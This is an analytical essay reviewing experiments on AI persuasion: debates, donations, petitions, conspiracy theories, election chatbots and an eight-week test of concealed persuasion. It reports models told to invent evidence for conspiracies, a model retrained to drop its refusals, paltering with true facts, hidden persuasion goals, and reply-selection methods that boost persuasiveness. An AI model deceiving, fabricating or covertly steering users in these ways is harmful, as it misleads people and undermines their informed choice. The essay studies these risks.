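An AI that persuades people by making many claims is more dangerous if they can't tell which ones are true. An automated system extracted the factual claims from every persuader's messages and checked them by searching the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

Participants barely noticed inaccurate claims. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between that rating and the share of claims an automated checker found inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The checker probably made mistakes, which would weaken the correlation, but it would have to be very unreliable to hide a strong one. Participants also had little reason to check anything, since the answer didn't affect their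 own lives.

False claims may persuade as well as true ones. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This is weak evidence, because there were only 13 groups and a persuader who makes many claims usually makes many accurate ones too. Experiments in which an AI deliberately argues for something false are a more direct test. An AI that persuades by giving accurate information, however, could leave people better informed, provided they can take it all in.

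People might also be more careful if they knew what their partner was trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as an AI did not make it less persuasive, but telling people it was there to persuade them cut its effect by 6.83 points. People who knew its purpose argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Participants in the debater contest had no such warning, so the AI's 13-point effect may be too high an estimate for a campaign that openly states its purpose, though it may be about right for one that doesn't.

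### Real money for charity

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to give money rather than just move a slider on a screen. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about an unrelated topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

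The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per participant than the control conversation did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more, about three times the canvassers' gain. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. (Clark's figure of 10.8 points comes from the paper's first version.) The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including how much it helped them plan to act and how clearly it explained what a donation would do. These ratings can't be used to identify which technique worked, because they may only reflect that people who had just given money felt convinced.

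The canvassers knew the cause well, which makes the AI's lead more impressive. But they had to type, and much of a fundraiser's skill may lie in voice and manner. Giving away part of a £1 bonus from a researcher is also easier than signing up for a monthly payment from one's own bank account.

### What was left after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policy positions a second time, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

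The AI's remaining effect was still measurable most of a year after a single conversation, but it was small and uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers also had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not published a plan for it in advance. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser did not give a detectably larger share of it than the control group did.

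Nobody measured the attitudes in between, so the effect may have faded within days or over several months. Other experiments suggest that it can fade quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with a bot made people feel 9.75 points warmer towards the other political side, but most of that was gone a week later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) instead found an effect on moral judgements that was no smaller after two weeks. However, only about 50 people took part and the later result was barely statistically significant, so it is much weaker evidence.

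Someone who wanted to influence a vote on a known date could hold the conversations just before it, so the effect would have little time to fade. Changing a country's outlook permanently would require repeating the conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect or add to it. An eight-week field experiment on everyday chatbot use comes closer to answering that question.

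### Changing beliefs and changing actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether an AI could get people to act on a cause, which they may not do even when they agree with it. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI tried to get most of them to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The causes included nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the protection of trees. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

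In the first experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group that discussed something neutral. It also increased donations to the organisation by about 8 pence per person. In the second experiment, which used newer models and different strategies, the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 points, or about 20 extra signatures for every 100 conversations. Its effect on support for the petition was only 0.15 standard deviations.

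AI conversations that changed attitudes more did not reliably get more people to act. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, they compared eight strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

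Taken alone, these correlations are weak evidence, because the samples of 15 and 8 are small. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.18 from eight strategies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

The results for facts are more convincing because they appeared in both experiments. Telling the AI to fill the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, as it was in the contest with the debaters. But it was not among the best ways to get people to sign. In the first experiment it won about as many signatures as the other instructions, and in the second it came last of the eight strategies, adding 16.2 points. Helping people make a specific plan to act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI choose freely among all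 the strategies added the most, 23.7 points.

The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but it raised signing mainly among those who did. For example, someone who strongly favours police use of facial recognition might hear a dozen facts about its errors from the AI and favour it a little less, but still not sign a petition against it. Someone who has disliked the technology for years but never acted might sign after talking to the AI, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

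Beliefs can still affect behaviour. In the example, the second person signs partly because of what she already believed. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI strategies, not individual people. They also measured behaviour within minutes, whereas a change of belief might affect what someone does a year later, when the right occasion comes up. They did show that researchers can't assume the strategy that changes opinion most will also change behaviour most.

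This weakens the common argument about AI and elections that treats a ten-point shift on a rating scale as if it were a shift in votes. The AI beat the debaters at changing opinions, which would not by itself show that AI is better at getting people to act. The donation experiment is more relevant to that question because its participants gave up money.

It also points to a risk that opinion surveys would miss. Suppose two candidates each have 1,000 supporters, of whom 600 would normally vote. If an AI talks to one candidate's supporters and raises their turnout by five percentage points, that candidate wins by 650 votes to 600, or 52% to 48%. The AI would not need to change anyone's mind to do this, so a poll of all 2,000 people could find the same opinions as before. The petition results don't prove that an AI could raise turnout this way, because voting takes more effort than signing a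 petition online.

### How far the results reach

The people in these experiments had all agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Both teams say such conversations would be hard to reproduce at scale without payment, which is close to Simon's objection about attention. The experiments therefore measure what an AI can do once it has someone's attention, but give little evidence of how often it would get it.

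The participants also heard from only one persuader, whereas in a real campaign the other side would respond. If both sides used the same AI, their advantages might largely cancel out, but the company supplying it could still favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

All the conversations were in text, where the AI's speed gives it the greatest advantage. Debaters might do better in person, because people talk much faster than they type and a listener can't skim a spoken list of 37 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that video would help humans much, since recent studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. But those studies tested one-way messages, so their findings may not apply to face-to-face arguments.

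Finally, the persuaders and participants were strangers to each other. Friends, family and doctors may be far more persuasive than a champion debater one has never met, and the AI might not outperform them. But participants had no prior relationship with the AI either, so these experiments don't show how a long-trusted assistant would compare with friends, family and doctors.

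## Persuading people of false claims

The AI that beat the champion debaters made far more factual claims than they did, and its listeners barely noticed which claims were inaccurate. An honest persuader might still have an advantage, because true conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults to test which of these advantages matters more. They published the results in January 2026, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, and revised them in July.

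### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then had a typed conversation, usually five to ten minutes long, with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. An automated checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an AI arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a false claim.

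The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research group FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost no requests. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with it.

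There was no control group, but in earlier experiments of this kind, people who chatted about something else showed almost no change. The two groups in the first experiment also moved about 26 points apart, which ordinary drift can't explain.

The truth may have one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that large changes of mind may favour accurate beliefs. But part of the gap may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

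Participants also preferred the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and said it gave them more new information, though they rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind. This is probably because they already half believed the theory, so the honest AI had to contradict them.

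People who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction, which fits the argument that trust makes an assistant more influential. But people who used AI often were harder to persuade, so heavy use alone may not make people easier to persuade. Political views, religion and age made no reliable difference.

### Corrections

After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information. A second AI, which had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions, then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less confident in it than they were at the start. The person who had become 99% sure about the aircraft was 10% sure afterward.

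These were almost ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and followed an admission that the first AI had misled them. Someone whose own assistant misleads them gets no such admission. The correction also came last. Nobody tested whether an AI could revive the theory afterwards, so the experiments don't show what people would end up believing if honest and dishonest chatbots took turns persuading them.

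### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and the increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. It remained about as good at arguing against theories, lowering belief by 11 points. The researchers had not registered a separate plan for this experiment, but the drop in how well GPT-4o promoted theories was large and statistically clear.

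The instruction reduced the AI's effect in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it listed facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the AI argued for the theory but with weaker material, and raised belief by 7 to 8 points, or 64% of the ordinary model's effect. Of the 7 points that the instruction removed, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and roughly 3 from the AI failing to argue its assigned side.

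The fourth experiment tested four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told the models to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
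| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and openly declined in another 16%. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that rarely promotes a conspiracy theory on request, and that three other developers had not. The experiment used each model's default settings, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would behave if someone retrained it the way FAR.AI retrained GPT-4o. Such a safeguard also doesn't protect against the developer who controls it.

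The truth did have a clear advantage in what people were willing to repeat. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to post it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public because being wrong can damage their reputation.

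If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs would spread slowly from person to person, and an AI would have to talk to most people directly to change a country's opinion. But people can vote based on beliefs they would never post, so researchers who watched only social media would underestimate how many people the AI had convinced.

### Chatbots that campaigned for candidates

Political campaigns rarely involve claims as plainly false as most conspiracy theories. Two papers from December 2025 tested AI persuasion on ordinary politics. Both used models, such as GPT-4o, that newer ones have since surpassed, so the effect sizes they found are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

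*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before three national elections. The participants were 2,306 Americans in 2024, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant.

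In the United States, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidates by about 10 points. One explanation for the smaller effect in the United States, given in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, is that Americans had already heard most of the arguments, while the Canadian campaign had only just begun.

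The chatbot arguing for the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, was also more persuasive when it could use facts. With facts, the share of participants who intended to vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence.

The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the American experiment, the statistical model that Lin and colleagues fitted to the accuracy scores implies that the gap shrank from about 35 points out of 100 in the first message to about 9 by the fourth. Chatbots on both sides made errors. For example, a pro-Harris chatbot said that she supported Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped.

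No one had instructed the models to produce this difference, and the researchers found a similar pattern when they gave the same task to 12 other models. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told AFP that the models probably mirror their training data, because right-leaning content on the internet tends to be less accurate, as Vanguard reported. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude more broadly in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that AI persuasion can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when models are instructed to be truthful.

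The accuracy scores came from another AI, so they could also be biased. Lin and colleagues found that its ratings of a separate set of news articles correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of professional fact-checkers. They also showed 80 of its assessments to a politically balanced group of 801 people, who on average agreed with each one. This second check is weaker evidence than the first because people may go along with a confident assessment they have just read. The scores also measure partisanship as well as falsehood, since the AI gave some messages a score of zero largely for being one-sided praise, including one that called Harris transparent and one that praised Trump's integrity.

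If accuracy made a chatbot more persuasive, the left-leaning or centrist candidates should have gained more votes. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the opponent's, and gives the difference in the share who said they would vote for that candidate.

| Election | Candidate with the more accurate chatbot | Candidate with the less accurate chatbot |
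|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, 3.1 points | Trump, 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, 8.4 points | Poilievre, 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 points | Nawrocki, 6.3 points |

The more accurate side did better in two countries and worse in the third, but all three differences were well within the margin of error. The candidates also differed in many other ways, so these results can't rule out a small advantage for accuracy, but they suggest that voters did not punish the less accurate chatbots much.

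### How long the effect lasted

The American participants answered the same questions again more than a month later. Lin and colleagues compared how much each person's answers had changed right after the conversation and by the follow-up, and estimated that about a third of the change remained. A simpler comparison of the two groups gave a similar figure, 26%, but the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of a third therefore depends on the assumption that nothing except the conversation made the same people change at both times.

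The second paper has firmer evidence on how long the persuasion lasts. In a British experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater contest, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, but they suggest that most of the loss happens in the first few weeks.

### The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy

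*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Its 76,977 British participants talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text, could add more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

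The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models, which had started at 7.3. With the same method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a capable persuader without using a large company's model or obeying its rules.

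Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence also raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average. The researchers gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on details such as age, gender and party, but no method added more than 1 point. However, an assistant that someone had used for a long time would know far more about them.

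The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Overall, it was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. Waldron reports that Rand suspects a model pushed to produce more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

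The false claims may be a side effect of making more claims overall. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information. It made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, models that made more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini and was at least as persuasive.

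The researchers estimated that a model combining the best methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. It would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 and 1 in an average conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so leaving out the 7 inaccurate ones might reduce the 15.9-point effect by around 2 points. This figure is rough because the link between claims and persuasion may not be entirely causal, but an honest campaign would probably lose little persuasive power by checking its facts.

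An AI that must be accurate loses more of its persuasive power when fewer true facts favour its position. The accuracy instruction did not measurably weaken the AI that argued against conspiracy theories, since it had plenty of true material, but it removed more than half the effect of the AI that argued for them. Truth therefore gives the honest side an advantage mainly when something forces both sides to be accurate. Most political positions have many true facts in their favour, so an accuracy rule would restrain a campaign for a tax cut much less than a campaign for a conspiracy theory.

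### Misleading people with true facts

GPT-4o still persuaded people of conspiracy theories when instructed to be accurate, partly by paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores. Among those with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average for all its conversations.

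Suppose a town has built a cycle lane on Mill Road, and an AI is trying to convince a resident that the council hid a danger. It tells her: "Before the lane opened, an engineer sent the council a written warning. The council built the lane anyway. In the next year 12 cyclists were injured on Mill Road, twice as many as the year before. The council has never published the warning."

Every sentence is true, so a fact-checker who looked up each one would find nothing to correct. But the engineer's warning was about drainage, and the council doesn't publish routine letters. The number of people cycling on the road also rose from 200 a day to 800, so each cyclist's risk of injury halved. The order of the sentences is also misleading, because it makes the injuries seem to be what the engineer had predicted.

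In the election experiment, a chatbot told a voter that Trump had publicly promised not to cut Social Security or Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people. The automated checker confirmed the promise and gave the message 75 out of 100. It also noted omissions, including Trump's earlier openness to cuts and his past budgets, which had proposed to reduce Medicare spending.

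A rule against paltering would have to cover the impression an argument leaves as well as its sentences. One test is whether the listener would still accept the conclusion after hearing the most important facts on the other side. The resident would probably change her mind about the cover-up once she knew what the warning said. The test is harder to apply to the question of whether the town should keep the lane, because people who know all the facts may still disagree. Whoever enforces the rule would also have to decide which omitted facts were important.

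## Eight weeks of concealed persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the subject of each conversation and paid people to take part. Most everyday chatbot conversations are about things like recipes or difficult emails, and politics comes up only occasionally. A company that wanted to change its users' opinions could wait for those moments and argue for its position without telling anyone. This is stealth persuasion, and users can't decline it because they don't know it is happening.

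In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested how well concealed persuasion works. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

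The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, or about 1 and 21 more people in every 100 taking the side the chatbot argued for. The points in earlier experiments were instead points on 0–100 rating scales.

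The 21 points may not apply to issues on which people have firm opinions. If attitudes follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly divided, a shift of 0.36 SD moves only about 14% of people across the midpoint. Because the 21 points exceed this, many participants probably started close to the midpoint.

### Did the hidden arguments have any effect?

An effect of 0.034 SD is small enough to be due to chance. If the three groups were equal, each had about 1,053 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 SD, which would put the true effect between about −0.05 and 0.12 SD. Adjusting for each person's starting answers can narrow this range, but those answers would have to correlate with the final ones at above roughly 0.9 to distinguish an effect of 0.034 SD from zero. On the yes-or-no question, the simple margin would be about 4 points either side of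 the 1-point estimate.

The open conversation's effect is about four times the same margin, so it is almost certainly real. Even the top of the rough range for the hidden arguments, 0.12 SD, is a third of the open conversation's effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this kind of hidden persuasion is much weaker than an open conversation, but it can't show whether the hidden arguments had a small effect or none.

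### Why they did so little

The average effect of 0.034 SD could have arisen in two ways. Most participants may have discussed the policy with the chatbot and barely changed their views, or a few may have discussed it and changed their views a lot. If one in ten had brought up the policy, and the chatbot had persuaded them as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.036 SD, close to what Kalla found.

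If the arguments themselves were weak, people could talk to such a chatbot far more without much danger, but if the topic just rarely came up, the effect should grow as people use AI for more of their lives.

Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the concealed persuasion had less effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people's views shifted less when they knew the chatbot was there to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a pair of experiments on how AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that such a warning made no detectable difference. Neither suggests that openness makes a chatbot more persuasive. Some of Kalla's participants may have guessed what their chatbot was doing and resisted it, but the people in the open conversation had even more reason to resist, and their views still shifted ten times as much.

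An AI with a hidden goal can also change people's minds when the topic is fixed in advance. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that in one condition the model had a hidden goal but was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. It used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8% of its responses, compared with 30.3% when the researchers told it to manipulate people. It still shifted some participants' beliefs. Those participants had to exchange at least five messages with it about a topic the researchers had picked, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up.

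Timing also favoured the open conversation, which came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had little time to fade. If it faded as fast as the effects in the earlier British experiment and the debater contest, it would shrink from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 after one month and 0.05 after ten. The effect of the hidden arguments would presumably fade too if they stopped, but a company using them would not need to stop.

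### Why survey experiments may overstate the danger

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Open persuasion works well, but people can close the window or ask about something else. Stealth persuasion is harder to avoid but hardly works. If both findings hold outside the experiment, neither open nor stealth persuasion gives a chatbot as much influence as the survey results suggest.

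Most research on AI persuasion does depend on what Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call "enforced exposure". Kalla has run such experiments too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which he co-wrote, surveyed 19,145 people and found AI models more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In its first study, participants watched a video or chatted with an AI about immigration or the minimum wage, then immediately gave their views. In the DeepMind study, even the people who didn't talk to an AI had to turn over six cards of arguments before they could continue.

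The choice of issues can also raise the measured effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used 60 policy positions, chosen from a pool of 688 because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Of the 60, the position on which AI had been least persuasive ranked at the 66th percentile of the pool. This selection was sensible for testing a warning label, since a label can't reduce an effect that isn't there, but the average effect on these issues would be too high for politics in general.

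Payment may matter mostly for getting people to start. In the British study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues required participants to stay for only two turns of conversation, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. People who have begun to argue with a chatbot apparently tend to continue, although some of these participants may have felt obliged to do more than the minimum. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, who helped run that study, also points out that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, and that getting people to engage is hard.

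### A small effect on a large number of people

A weak method can persuade more people than a strong one if it reaches enough people. The table applies Kalla's estimates to a hypothetical chatbot with 50 million users.

| Hypothetical method | People reached | Effect (percentage points) | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden arguments to all users | 50 million | 1 | 500,000 |
| Open conversation, 1% of users accept | 500,000 | 21 | 105,000 |
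| Open conversation, 5% of users accept | 2.5 million | 21 | 525,000 |

The hidden method wins if few people accept an open conversation. The two are equal when 1/21 of users accept, or about 4.8%.

The 1% in the table is a guess, but it is close to what one American firm has seen. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Vector Political, which trains AI agents to canvass for Democratic campaigns, sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterm elections and got over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2% of the messages. The share of people who replied could be higher, because a campaign may text the same voter several times. If every conversation had worked as well as Kalla's open one, they would have moved about 7,350 people, spread over many races.

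The 500,000 figure depends on more doubtful assumptions. It requires all 50 million users to bring up the policy about as often as Kalla's participants did, and to start out disagreeing with the company. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, whereas a company trying to sway opinion would push everyone toward the same position. If half the users already agreed with the company, only 25 million would be left to convert, and the total would fall to 250,000. The same problem would reduce the figures for open conversations.

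Above all, the calculation depends on the 1-point effect being real. The experiment was so small that its margin of error is about 4 points, so the true effect might be zero, and the hidden arguments would move nobody, or it might be as high as 5 points, and they would move 2.5 million people. A company considering such a campaign would be risking a scandal for an effect that might not exist.

These are also changes of opinion about a single policy, and some would fade. They can't be counted as votes either, because Hackenburg and colleagues found a gap between attitudes and actions in the petition experiments.

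A narrower version of Kalla's conclusion still holds after this calculation: survey experiments overstate how much a chatbot is likely to influence any one user in ordinary use. But the danger to a democracy also depends on how many users there are and whether they are all pushed in the same direction, and the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

### Attention as the bottleneck

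Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, objected in September 2026 that the real obstacle is getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. Kalla's results had not yet come out.

Kalla's experiment supports him on attention. It fits less well with his claim about existing views, because the open conversation greatly changed the opinions people had already given about a policy. But many of those opinions may have been weak, and nobody has shown that the new ones lasted.

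Simon's own figures also show how easily reach can outweigh skill. He reports that conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single, static messages such as a social media post, so a post seen by twice as many people would have a larger total effect. Most posts and advertisements have a much bigger advantage in reach than that, because people see them without having to do anything. In a survey experiment with 5,267 people, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that chatbots were no more persuasive overall than short videos of a human speaker. The typical participant had to type 89 words to the chatbot, whereas people in the video group only had to watch. Newer models have since become more persuasive than advertisements, but people still have to be willing to type to them.

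Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment with people in the United States and Britain found that they viewed political outreach less favorably when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI. A campaign that sends millions of AI messages might therefore win over some of the people who answer but annoy many of those who don't.

Simon's objection is weaker for the maker of a popular assistant, which already has its users' attention and needs only a political topic to discuss with them. The company could introduce one by having the assistant mention the minimum wage when a user asks about running a café, or by slanting the morning's news summary. Kalla's chatbot only responded when the policy came up naturally, so the experiment doesn't measure what a pushier one could do. A pushier chatbot would expose users to more persuasion, but they would also be more likely to notice it.

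### "Where is all the AI persuasion?"

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay published on the forum LessWrong a week before Kalla's paper, argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. If AI can persuade people better than champion debaters can, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use it. Tadepalli accepts that AI systems perform extremely well in studies, but he finds no evidence of them working elsewhere.

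Tadepalli thinks this matters well beyond politics. AI has made its clearest progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and people disagree about whether that progress will extend to "fuzzy" tasks, which are hard to score. Persuasion is a rare fuzzy task where researchers can compare test results with real-world effects. If AI is superhuman at persuasion in tests but has no effect outside them, good test results in other fuzzy fields, including AI research, may be misleading too.

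The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to support him. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. Republicans sponsored most of the ads, but the Democrats won a landslide, as many polls had predicted. Covert foreign campaigns also struggled to find an audience. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles.

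This is a poor test of what AI can do in conversation, because the advertisements were one-way messages and many showed scenes too absurd to believe. There is also no second election without AI to compare with this one, so the ads' effect on the result is unknown. Without them, the Republicans might have lost by a little more, or by a little less if voters resented the ads.

The foreign campaigns are better evidence, but they appear to have lacked reach. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that an operation must first reach an audience and that most small ones probably fail to. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, added that some interference may not have come to light yet, partly because targets have a reason to keep quiet.

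That caveat does little to weaken Tadepalli's main point. If AI were moving large numbers of voters by 20 points, pollsters would see large shifts in opinion that nobody could explain. The absence of such shifts is good evidence against huge effects, but almost no evidence against a one-point effect, which pollsters couldn't distinguish from the other changes in opinion from month to month.

Kalla's results also suggest an explanation for the gap other than the one that would worry AI researchers. An openly persuasive conversation worked on people who had just spent eight weeks with an ordinary chatbot, so the stealth chatbot seems to have lacked the chance to persuade people rather than the skill. If so, its failure to persuade is better evidence about how people spend their attention than about whether AI can do fuzzy tasks. Tadepalli could answer that winning attention is part of persuading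 people in the real world, and perhaps the fuzziest part. A human organiser has to work out whom to approach and when, and the experiments in which AI has done well remove that work.

### An adviser used for hours a day

An AGI would face some of the same limits as Kalla's chatbot. It couldn't argue about a policy that never came up, and each time it steered the conversation toward one, it would give an attentive user another reason to be suspicious. People would still forget arguments they had heard in passing. Many would use it for work or companionship and never discuss politics with it.

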